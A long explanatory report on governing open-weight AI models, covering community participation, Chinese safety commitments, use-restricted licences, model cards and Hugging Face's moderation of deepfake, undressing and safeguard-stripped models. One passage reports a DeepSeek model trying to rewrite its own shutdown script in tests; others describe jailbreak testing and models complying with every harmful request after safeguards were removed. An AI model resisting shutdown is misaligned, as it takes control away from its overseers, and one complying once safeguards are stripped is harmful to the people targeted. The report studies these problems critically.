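Participants also disagreed about whether openness should have exceptions. One group wrote both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". Some participants wanted communities to have real power over data and models, including the power to withdraw them. A community that used this power, such as an Indigenous group that kept recordings of its language private, might have to give up the name "open source", just as a developer who forbids harmful uses does.

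Smith and colleagues found these conflicts mostly by comparing written proposals, not by recording arguments, so they can't say how many participants held each view. Most participants were based in the United States. The organisers avoided seeking consensus because it can silence minorities, and they recommend continued negotiation and several kinds of openness for different situations. This approach suits a choice about whether to publish a dataset, since communities can decide differently, but it is less helpful for liability, where a court has to decide whether a particular developer owes a hospital money. Smith and colleagues also warn that companies benefit when these disputes stay unresolved, since a company can then find a respectable argument for almost any degree of openness.

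### Who has the time to take part

Volunteers have to fit meetings around jobs and families. Masakhane relied on volunteers to run its community until too many left for new jobs or other commitments, then decided to hire a manager. SpeakLeash has about 3,500 people on its chat server, but only around 100 are active. A core group that stays for years can easily end up making decisions for everyone else, even if nobody intended this.

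Some work also earns less recognition. An interviewee from the National Library of Norway told Linåker and colleagues that everybody wants to train models and "nobody wants to do the data work". Yet data work includes safety tasks such as removing private information.

Differences in language and location also make coordination harder. For the Aya project, Cohere's non-profit research arm recruited more than 3,000 contributors to improve AI in 101 languages. Organisers often held the same meeting four times to suit different time zones, and found that local leaders preferred a range of online platforms, including WhatsApp. BigScience's organisers wrote personal invitations to people outside their own networks, with particular attention to South America and African languages. The Smith workshop paid for about a third of its participants to travel.

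The size of Aya is good evidence that such efforts bring in more people, and its contributors had some choice over how much to do and whether to lead. But none of these projects has tested whether wider recruitment changes developers' safety decisions.

Organisations with close ties to a developer have other ways to be heard. AI Singapore, a public research institute that adapts models for Southeast Asia, discussed Meta's plans for Llama in private chat channels and got early access to models. It also built a version of its own model with Google. It wanted better support for the region's languages, which many people would welcome. But an ordinary user with the same request would probably have to post it in a public forum and hope someone at the company read it.

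### Whether the leading Chinese developers take part

Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, so shared standards would have limited effect without them. But only one Chinese developer, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), signed the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies and that their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest.

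That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed similar commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the two texts as closely matched. Separate agreements can produce similar rules without a shared organisation, but they don't let either side check whether the other is complying.

There is some direct contact. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported that more than 30 people met in May as part of a programme to write international standards for responsible AI. One of the programme's two leaders directs the AI institute of a Chinese government research academy. Chinese developers also cooperate on technical matters. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence submits its models to community-run tests, and engineers at Ant Group suggest improvements to shared software for running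 models. But agreeing when not to release a model is much more contentious than testing how well it performs.

Published safety results are rare. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found a safety result for only 31, and only nine of those results were available by the launch date. The companies may have run other tests privately. The Decoder also reports that in American government tests, DeepSeek's models were on average twelve times as vulnerable as comparable American models to prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. Because the American government competes with China in AI, an independent repeat of the tests would be useful.

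DeepSeek has since published a policy that could make its decisions easier to check. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company announced on 3 December that it would approve online access and the release of weights separately. Before releasing weights, it will compare the model with the strongest open model available and with leading closed ones. The policy refers to red lines in a framework by two Chinese organisations, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. About a week earlier, Concordia had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. It is encouraging that DeepSeek drew on a framework co-written by a recent critic, but the policy is too new to show whether the company will ever withhold a model's weights.

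Political rivalry may still make a joint standard difficult. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* quotes a Chinese law professor who argues that countries using China's open models will also come to accept its technical standards and rules, which the professor calls "using technology to carry rules". Governments that share this view, or fear it, have a reason to treat safety standards as a contest for influence. Participants at the forum Osborne describes saw neutral open source foundations as places where companies could develop common standards. Such foundations have a good record with shared software, but Osborne gives no example of one that has persuaded rival AI developers to accept a common limit on what they release.

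## Do licences and model documentation change what people do?

A developer can set rules for its own model without waiting for rivals to agree. The usual tools are a licence that forbids harmful uses and a model card that describes the model's risks. Both take little effort to produce, and the developer can publish them with the weights. But other people then modify the model and build it into products, and the users of those products will see the terms and warnings only if somebody passes them on.

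### How a use-restricted licence works

The best-known use-restricted licences are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. The image model Stable Diffusion was released under one of them, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (Rombach, Esser and contributors, 2022). It lets anyone copy, modify and sell the model, but forbids 11 kinds of use, including harassing people, spreading false information to hurt someone, and giving medical advice.

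Other terms apply these restrictions to later recipients of the model. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include the same restrictions in their own licence or contract and give the recipient a copy of the original licence. Running the model as an online service counts as passing it on. Derivatives include new models trained on Stable Diffusion's output to perform similarly.

Some developers put their restrictions in a separate document called an acceptable use policy. Meta makes its policy part of the Llama licence. Alibaba also has a policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). Most Qwen models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows any use.

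*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) found 22 different restrictions in seven licences. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, while fewer covered health or military uses. One of the four developers interviewed for the paper said licensing was outside the team's expertise. Copying an existing licence is easier than writing a new one, which may be why an image generator's licence forbids medical advice. That clause came from BigScience's licence, written for a language model.

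### Following one clause to the user

BigCode adapted BigScience's licence text for models that write code and added a ban on generating or spreading malware. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a guide to the licence's first version, gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a BigCode model and sells it as a coding assistant.

The malware ban applies to the company as soon as it uses the model. BigCode takes "malware" to imply an intent to harm, so a security professional who writes attack code to test a client's network probably complies with the licence. But the company would break it by fine-tuning the model on known malicious code to automatically produce more.

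The coding assistant counts as a derivative. The company can sell it on its own terms, but those terms must include the malware ban. A customer who asks the assistant for ransomware breaks a contract with the company, which can close the account. The assistant may write the ransomware anyway, because the ban doesn't alter the weights. BigCode acknowledges that its models have no built-in mechanism for restricting use.

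The company could presumably sue the customer for breaking its terms, but it is less clear whether the original developer could. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) notes that BigScience's general licence requires anyone who passes on the model to make the restrictions "enforceable", but doesn't specify by whom. A company must also "require" its users to comply, which might or might not mean suing those who don't.

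Victims, such as a hospital that loses its computers to the ransomware, are in a weaker position because they never signed anything. American courts sometimes let outsiders enforce a contract that was intended to benefit them. Mitchell mentions that the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, tested this idea in ordinary software by suing the television maker Vizio under an open-source licence, on the grounds that it had bought Vizio's televisions. Mitchell suggests that a stronger AI licence could state explicitly that people affected by abuse may enforce it, and could require developers to report suspected violations to the original developer.

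### Why enforcement is doubtful

As of December 2024, no AI developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its terms of use, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024). Some had suspended accounts. Developers had possible cases to bring, since many people had used Stable Diffusion to make fake sexual images of real people. San Francisco's City Attorney sued companies that had modified open models for this purpose, but that was a public lawsuit, not a developer enforcing its licence. In May 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) still described such use restrictions as untested in court.

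Lawsuits are expensive, but Henderson and Lemley point out that some of these developers are among the world's largest companies. They suspect the bigger problem is that copyright may not protect model weights. A licence gives people permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid, such as copying a program. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and the developer has little basis for imposing conditions.

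Courts accept that copyright protects source code, which programmers write. Weights are numbers that a training program calculates, and Henderson and Lemley argue that a court could see them as a functional procedure rather than a creative work. Chae and colleagues also think copyright is unlikely to protect weights, because it requires a human author, but they note there is no settled precedent.

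This doubt also weakens more carefully drafted licences. BigCode's final licence permits use of the model only on condition that users obey the restrictions. Someone who breaks such a condition may be infringing copyright as well as breaking a contract, but only if copyright protects the model.

A licence that relies on contract law alone binds only the people who agreed to it, and somebody who got the weights from an unofficial copy may never have accepted any terms. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows. Henderson and Lemley don't entirely regret these limits, because such terms can discourage honest research and competition. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid.

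### How often the restrictions get lost

Use-restricted licences spread quickly at first. In their 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues counted 209 models with a RAIL licence on Hugging Face in September 2022, about 1% of licensed models. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24%. In their 2025 study, the share was 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, or roughly 78,000. The number apparently kept growing while other licences grew faster, although the two studies may have defined the category differently.

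Developers of popular models have both added and removed restrictions on use. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model and then released R1 under the MIT licence, and Google dropped its restrictions with Gemma 4. But Longpre and colleagues found that, weighted by downloads, licences with acceptable use policies had been replacing unrestricted ones.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, studied what happens to licences when programmers build these models into applications. They searched GitHub for programs that loaded any of 9,112 popular models and scanned the programs' licence files. Programs kept AI-specific licences, a category that includes Llama's as well as RAIL, only 0.4% of the time. The two licences conflicted in 35.5% of all links between a model and a program, usually because the programmer had chosen a permissive licence.

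The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules for deciding what counts as a conflict. Under the rules of a European Commission licensing tool, which was not designed for AI-specific restrictions, only 3.2% of the links conflicted. Jewitt and colleagues also built a program that could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts, so many would be easy to fix in principle.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. AI-specific licences survived the step from model to application 4.2% of the time. This is higher than the earlier study's 0.4%, but the samples differed, so it doesn't show that programmers have become more careful. Of the 321 applications in the sample that used BigCode's StarCoder and had a recognisable licence, 314 had dropped the AI-specific one, leaving no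 record of the malware ban.

Most fine-tuned models seem to keep the licence of the model they came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared about 320,000 fine-tuned models with their original models and found a different licence in 15% of cases. Most changes were to looser terms. People who replaced Gemma's licence, for example, most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though Gemma's licence required them to pass on its terms. The 15% covers licences of every kind, so it doesn't show how often people drop use restrictions.

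A missing label doesn't prove a breach, because many of the GitHub programs probably contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face, where its licence is still displayed. The person running the program could look up the terms but has no particular reason to.

Programmers also neglect terms that hardly anyone objects to, such as the requirement in permissive licences to keep the licence text and copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 95.8% of models labelled with such a licence didn't include its full text. Even among applications using models with complete documents, only 5.75% kept the model's notice. So most programmers who drop a ban on malware probably aren't rejecting it, and may never have read it. Hugging Face and GitHub could help by showing a model's terms next to each application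 that uses it, as Jewitt and colleagues recommend in *Don't Trust the Label*, but this would not stop anyone who intends to break the terms.

### What model cards contain

A model card can prevent harm even though it doesn't prohibit any use. If a hospital learns from the card that a model often gets drug doses wrong, it can decide not to use the model for prescriptions. But the card has to contain that warning, and early evidence was discouraging. Choksi and colleagues cite a study by Pepe and colleagues in which 14% of models had declared training data, 18% had documentation of possible biases and 31% had a stated licence.

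Newer counts give different answers for Hugging Face as a whole and for its most popular models:

| | Pepe and colleagues | Newer counts across Hugging Face | 500 most downloaded models, January 2026 (Chae and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a model card | Not given | 67% (Laufer and colleagues) | 99.6% |
| States a licence | 31% | 38% (McDuff and colleagues) | 85% |
| Declares training data | 14% | 7.1% (Jewitt and colleagues) | Not given |
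| Covers possible biases | 18% | Not given | 37% use a related word |

The apparent fall in declared training data may not be real, because the 7.1% covers only models whose developers filled in a particular machine-readable field. Documentation of popular models looks much better. Chae and colleagues report that 75.2% of the 500 models have safety information, but they measured this by searching for keywords. Their keywords for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers include any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities would count, and the true share is probably lower.

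Chae and colleagues also found that a model's popularity barely predicted how much safety language its card contained. The developer mattered more. Meta and Google used many of the keywords, while Alibaba used few, even though many people build on its Qwen models.

Warnings, like licence terms, may not reach users. Laufer and colleagues found that the original model's card was on average about twice as long as the derivative's. About 30% of derivatives had cards with a phrase like "automatically generated". Some shortening is reasonable, because a derivative's card can link to the original. But fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so the original's test results may not apply to the derivative.

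### Three layers and a safety card

Chae and colleagues argue that cards, acceptable use policies and licences fail partly because developers treat them as separate documents. They want the card to describe the model, the policy to set out which uses are unacceptable, and the licence to give the policy legal force. At present these documents often conflict. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without requiring users to accept further terms, so a separate policy like Qwen's has little legal standing. American courts are also sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Chae and colleagues therefore drafted a version of Apache 2.0 for open-weight models, with an acceptable use policy attached.

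For the information layer, they propose a standard "safety card". It starts with basic facts about the model and its intended uses, then covers the model's heritage, meaning the base model and any other models that influenced it, such as one that wrote its training examples or graded its answers. Without this information, a developer might unknowingly inherit another model's blind spots. The card then covers safety training and whether people or another AI system provided the feedback.

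The developer then reports how the model behaved in tests, which include direct requests for harmful help, requests disguised as fiction, and conversations that escalate gradually. The card also has a space for how much effort it took to bypass the safeguards and which method worked best, information that would be useful to attackers as well as defenders.

Anyone who fine-tunes the model should update the model card and repeat the safety tests. A company selling a coding assistant, for example, would name StarCoder as the base model, describe its changes, and check whether the assistant had become more likely to write malware when asked.

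Chae and colleagues make scores on standard safety tests optional because they consider a model's origins more important. That priority seems doubtful for the most capable models. A model's origins can help explain a danger, but a hosting site needs to know how dangerous the model is when deciding whether to accept it.

Critics might say that disclosure rules often fail, as nutrition labels and privacy notices have. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of safety cards are mostly developers, who can better use the information. Filling in the cards may be a bigger problem. The template has eight main sections after its introduction, while the median model card in Laufer and colleagues' study had about 238 words. Small developers would probably leave much of the template blank unless software filled in the routine parts.

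Developers also have an incentive to make their models look safe. Chae and colleagues think selective disclosure would be harder if the model card, policy and licence had to agree. But the same developer could write all three, so their agreement would be weak evidence. Independent audits, which Chae and colleagues also recommend, would be more convincing.

### Are use restrictions just for show?

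One objection is that licences with use restrictions aren't open source. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, readily accepts this. The restrictions can also block useful applications. Under the Stable Diffusion licence, a hospital could not use a derivative of the model to interpret medical scans, even if the hospital had made it accurate enough. The RAIL Initiative suggests asking the original developer for a separate licence, but this is difficult if the developer was a temporary group of volunteers like BigScience.

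Choksi and colleagues object that use restrictions can be "governance theater", protecting the publisher from liability without doing much about harm. Mitchell found the BigScience licence "more acknowledgment than battle cry" because so much about its enforcement was vague. The studies of GitHub support this criticism, since a restriction can't influence a user who never sees it.

The RAIL Initiative describes a licence of this kind as the developer's statement of how people should use the model. Defenders don't claim that these licences will stop every criminal. A developer who discovers a violation should first talk to the person responsible, who may have made an honest mistake. If that fails, the developer can ask the hosting site to remove the offending model, and should go to court only in exceptional cases. Removal may be more practical than a lawsuit, because a site can act under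 its own rules without waiting for a court to decide whether copyright protects model weights.

Mitchell also thinks a credible threat of legal action can deter people, at least if the developer can identify them and they have something to lose. A company with a legal department may avoid a forbidden use even if the developer would probably never sue, while an anonymous person making ransomware has much less to fear.

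The licences can also change in response to complaints. BigScience's general licence required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of a model. This rule was meant for emergencies, such as a serious flaw in an older version, but some people worried that they would have to adopt every update, even a worse one. BigCode dropped the requirement, and so did another version of the Stable Diffusion licence.

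None of these studies measured whether a licence or model card reduces misuse. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking whether people obey use restrictions were "severely lacking". A program can find a licence file, but it can't easily tell whether someone is using the model for harassment. Chae and colleagues suggest comparing misuse of well-documented and poorly documented models over time and running experiments on developers' behaviour. They expect cause and effect to be hard to prove, because developers who write careful licences and cards may also train safer models.

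## Do the sites that host open models enforce their rules?

Hosting sites have their own rules, which apply to every model they carry, whatever its licence. After a model's release, these sites have more power to enforce rules than anyone else in the community. Most people find models through a few well-known sites, so a decision by one of them affects many users, even if the model later appears elsewhere.

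### What a host can do

A host can label a model, restrict access to it or remove it. Hugging Face lets uploaders require people to accept a licence and share their contact details before they download a model, and BigCode did this with StarCoder. Gorwa and Veale (2024) note in *Moderating model marketplaces* that explicit acceptance makes a licence more likely to bind people.

Deleting a model only prevents new downloads, but Hugging Face has more control over its Spaces, which are small web applications that run on its own computers. Many of them let visitors use a model in a browser. When Hugging Face shuts down a Space, the application stops working for everyone at once. This is the closest thing to a recall for open models, although anyone with the code and the weights can rebuild the application elsewhere.

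Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than social media posts and pictures. A moderator can look at a photograph and decide whether it breaks a rule, but an image model can produce any number of pictures, and the same model may draw landscapes for one person and fake nudes for another. The host has to decide whether to judge a model by its stated purpose, by what it can do, or by what people have done with it.

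### GPT-4chan and the first content rules

Hugging Face faced this choice publicly in the summer of 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher, had fine-tuned an open language model from EleutherAI on over 130 million posts from a message board known for racism and far-right extremism. He named the model GPT-4chan and used it to run a chatbot that posted more than 30,000 messages on the same board. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers.

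People argued about GPT-4chan on its discussion page. A graduate student reported trying the demo four times with harmless tweets. One reply was a racist slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion. He disapproved of the experiment but said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the browser demo and one-click installation. Hugging Face's staff later decided to block access completely, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

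The public discussion was useful because an outsider supplied evidence about the model and anyone could read Delangue's reasons. But the company made the decision, and it chose something stricter than he had offered in public. It also had no content policy to apply, only terms of service that let it remove anything that concerned it, "at our sole discretion".

Hugging Face's first content policy, in August 2022, had rules for comments but not for models. The company said only that models and datasets would be open to public discussion, and gave no principles for deciding the outcome. In June 2023, it replaced this policy with a list of banned content that also covered models. The list included sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, all sexual content involving minors, and code designed to break into computers. The company said it would also consider where a model came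 from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

A written list is more practical than debating each of three million models separately, but Gorwa and Veale point out that this one mixes different tests. Some entries depend on what a model was designed for and others on the harm it causes. A ban on content that "promotes" something could mean either. The company can therefore justify many different decisions under the same policy.

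### When a host removes too much

Hugging Face also bans content that violates "an applicable license". This rule could help developers enforce their use restrictions without suing, but the site accepts almost any licence, including some with strange terms.

In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let people generate recordings of China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. Its staff cited the licence for the model's voice software, which prohibits religious and political activities. Many countries would treat such a recording as legitimate satire. Hugging Face at first redacted its public record of the removal request. After journalists reported on a draft of Gorwa and Veale's paper, the company revealed more and said that the rights holder had made the request. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether Chinese officials were involved. They contrast this with GitHub's response to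 a similar demand from Chinese authorities in 2021, when it apparently refused to remove the material worldwide.

Users also changed the rules at GitHub. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's email server software, which hackers were already attacking. Security researchers were angry, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub and partly because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available. GitHub then drafted a policy to remove tools that supported ongoing attacks. After consulting its community, it adopted a narrower rule that applies when attackers use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware.

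The consultation brought the final rule closer to what security researchers wanted, but it is less clear whether it made anyone safer. The people who reply to a consultation on GitHub are mostly programmers, who know what they lose when useful code disappears. Customers of a company that hackers might attack are unlikely to hear about the consultation.

Fair moderation can also be expensive. In 2020 GitHub removed a popular program for downloading online videos after a complaint from the American recording industry. It restored the program after a public outcry and legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to help developers fight similar complaints. A smaller site might have left the program offline to avoid the risk.

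### Counting models of real people

Fake images of real people are a good test of enforcement, because few people defend making sexual images of someone without consent and Hugging Face's policy clearly forbids it. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 image models, each fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Nearly all of them were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People downloaded the Civitai models almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

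Not all of these models were for sexual images. About 15% of all the Civitai models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" were also tagged "sexy", and only 123 tags were "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). But uploaders had a reason to avoid these tags, since Civitai banned sexual images of real people. The researchers did not run the models, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how many would produce sexual images. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

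Hawkins and colleagues compared the two hosts by reading the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They identified 1,884 models for generating images of real people on Civitai (18% of those they checked there) and 197 on Hugging Face (4%). About 96% of the people depicted were women. The Hugging Face figure is probably too low, because the search there covered only models with the family's name in their title and at least ten downloads a month.

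The hosts' rules may explain some of the difference. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people shown, and the researchers found no mention of consent on any of the model pages they examined. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people on its own pages but did not explicitly ban models that could make them. An uploader could therefore advertise a model with innocent pictures, and people who downloaded it could use it to make suggestive ones.

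Civitai enforced some rules well. It prohibited realistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model designed to produce such depictions. The company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for sexual images of children. This suggests a host can keep out a particular kind of model if it looks for such models before anyone complains.

Enforcement would also be easier than it might seem from the total of 35,000 models. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the Civitai models, and one of them had uploaded 975. Closing the few busiest accounts would have removed many models, at least until the owners opened new accounts.

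### From Civitai to Hugging Face

In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that depict real people. Payment companies can cut off most of a site's income, so they have far more influence than the women in the images had. Their pressure can work quickly, but they don't answer to the site's users or to the people harmed, and they could just as easily demand the removal of legal material they found embarrassing.

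Many of the banned models soon reappeared on Hugging Face. In July 2025, the technology site 404 Media reported finding thousands of models of real people there. More than a week later, they were still online, the AI news site Transformer reported in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. According to Transformer, a few users had uploaded much of the collection as part of an effort to archive Civitai. One model appeared to produce sexual images of an actress as a teenager and had been available for almost five months.

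Hugging Face told Transformer that its team was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and asked people to report any they found. Transformer sent links to the models it had reviewed, and the company removed some. Others remained, including a video model whose description referred to a film the actress had made at 15. The company hadn't banned the most prolific uploaders, who still had many similar models on the site.

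Civitai's ban had some value, because its pages had made such models unusually easy to browse and compare. But people could still get the same files from another host, which was not enforcing its stricter written policy.

### The audit of Hugging Face's Spaces

A year later, the European non-profit AI Forensics used three different tests to examine what people could do on Hugging Face without downloading anything (Bouchaud and Semenzin, *Unmoderated by Design*, 2026).

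In the first, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task on 25 June 2026. They had an AI model, GLM-5.2, read the code of those that produce images or video and look for any moderation. Only 3% had code to check the finished images, and none checked what the user had typed or uploaded. Most of that 3% used a filter that comes with Stable Diffusion and blocks explicit images.

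The AI model may have misread some of the code. It also could not detect safeguards built into the image models, and an application needs fewer safeguards of its own if its model refuses to make sexual images. The second test checked the models directly. The researchers took the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant, gave each a picture of a woman, and asked it in plain words to undress her. Seven did so. The researchers used an AI-generated picture to avoid harming anyone, and they did not try to trick the models.

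The test covered only nine models and one request, so the true rate for all image-editing models could be quite different. Press reports described the nine as Spaces, but the researchers tested the models behind them. A Space can add its own filter to a model, though the first test suggests that few do. The result is still serious because these were among the first tools an ordinary visitor would see.

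For the third test, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people asked for. The Spaces always returned an error message instead of an image. Over a week, they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified 73% of the requests as sexual, and the researchers checked a sample of its work. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, involved a minor.

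The true share for Spaces of this kind could be lower than 73%, although Bouchaud and Semenzin consider that figure a minimum because they had not advertised theirs as sexual. People who want to remove a background from a photograph can use many ordinary programs, so an unfamiliar Space may mostly attract people whose requests those programs refuse. Someone who got an error message may also have reworded the request and been counted twice. The researchers also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. But even if the true share were half as high, such requests would be too common for a host to dismiss as rare abuse.

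Recognisable public figures accounted for only 3.6% of the requests. Most of the others, if real, were private people like the classmate in the earlier example, who would not know which website was involved.

### What Hugging Face and legislators did next

AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publishing them. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It also said filtering requests or scanning images across the whole site was not technically possible. Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, included these replies in a letter to Delangue (2026), taking them from a report in WIRED.

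Senator Hassan wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July, two days after the audit came out, and asked for answers by 20 August. The letter asked what checks a Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces could make sexual images of people without their consent, and how many Hugging Face had removed. It also asked how a person shown in such an image could notify the company, whether the company had ever tried to filter requests or scan images, and what exactly had prevented it. The letter did not order the company to do anything, but precise public questions are harder to answer with a general statement about values.

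The European Parliament approved a ban on undressing apps in June, before the audit appeared. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports the argument that such a ban is misdirected, because people can use the underlying tools on Hugging Face without any app.

An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) responds to the claim of technical impossibility by describing a prototype that automatically tests whether an application can make sexual images of someone without their consent. The researchers ran it on Hugging Face's Spaces and found some that could. This does not quite contradict Hugging Face, whose claim was about checking every request and every image. Testing each application once, and again whenever its code changes, is much less work. The company could start with the most popular Spaces and suspend those that fail.

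Hugging Face could also refuse to run image editors in Spaces unless they have a filter. Users can easily remove Stable Diffusion's included filter on a home computer, but Hugging Face controls what runs in Spaces. A filter would still block some legitimate artistic nudes and miss some harmful images.

### Models with their safeguards removed

Hugging Face faces a harder decision about language models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 were labelled "uncensored" or something similar, only about 0.2% of all the models there. The count depends on uploaders' labels, so it leaves out altered models without such a label, and it doesn't measure how capable each model is.

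A weak model is of little use to a hacker even without safeguards, but some of the altered models come from strong ones, such as GLM-5.3. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model whose refusals have been removed was not necessarily designed for any of these purposes. In early October, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had marketed it for offensive hacking. In November, the same uploader still had other altered models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3. Other people's models also remained, some of them advertised for offensive hacking. The creators of one said it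 had produced working ransomware in their tests. Such advertising may exaggerate a model's abilities, but it also states the model's purpose, which determines whether the policy prohibits it.

Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. It may have acted on a complaint about that model, or applied a distinction it hasn't published. Without knowing the reason, other uploaders can't tell what the rule is. They may conclude that they only need to describe their models more carefully, as uploaders on Civitai did.

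There is a reasonable case for hosting some of these models. Stokel-Walker interviewed a developer of software that removes safeguards, who regards safeguards as censorship and said that removing them simply "turns a model into an answering machine". Many people want such a model for harmless reasons, like the forum members who write horror stories. Security professionals need help with attack code, and researchers study altered models to learn how safeguards fail. GitHub has long hosted a toolkit of ready-made attacks because security testers use it, even though one of those attacks helped spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world.

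The comparison with GitHub has limits, because a toolkit takes some skill to use, while a capable model can explain each step to a beginner or carry it out. Defenders of hosting also point out that a serious criminal could remove the safeguards without help. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but sees a difference between what determined criminals can do and what a popular website offers to everyone. Removing the models from Hugging Face would not stop an experienced gang, but it might discourage people who would have tried an attack because the models were easy to download.

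Restricting access to these models might work better than either hosting them freely or deleting them. Users already have to accept conditions before they can download one of the altered versions of GLM-5.3, but the person who uploaded it has little reason to turn anyone away. Restrictions would be more effective if Hugging Face itself set the conditions for the most capable models and checked that applicants worked in security or research. That would cost money, and some users would resent having to identify themselves. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about the whole question.

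### What Nvidia would own

Hugging Face makes all of these decisions, and Nvidia may soon own it. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its yearly revenue, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investors had valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023.

Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every developer's models, keep supporting rival chips and cloud services, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks these promises, notes that Nvidia put several of them in a filing to the American financial regulator, including that people will be able to keep uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose.

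The promises are mainly about competition, which was also the main worry before the announcement. TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) reported in August that concerns about the site's neutrality were growing. Stanciuc considers that neutrality a big reason for the site's popularity. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers want and is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. As the owner, it could make rivals' models harder to find or less convenient to run.

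Safety rules raise a similar conflict of interest. If a competitor's model and one of Nvidia's had the same dangerous ability, Nvidia's employees would decide whether to restrict either one. They might decide fairly, but outsiders would struggle to check this unless the company explained its reasons, which Hugging Face has often failed to do. The promise about uploading and downloading also complicates moderation. Read literally, it would prevent Hugging Face from deleting an undressing tool. Nvidia presumably doesn't mean that, but an uploader could quote the promise when objecting to a stricter rule.

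A rich owner could also improve enforcement. Huang says Nvidia could help with safety and model evaluation, among other things, and Nvidia could easily afford more moderators and automatic tests of popular Spaces. Hugging Face's record as an independent company left room for improvement.

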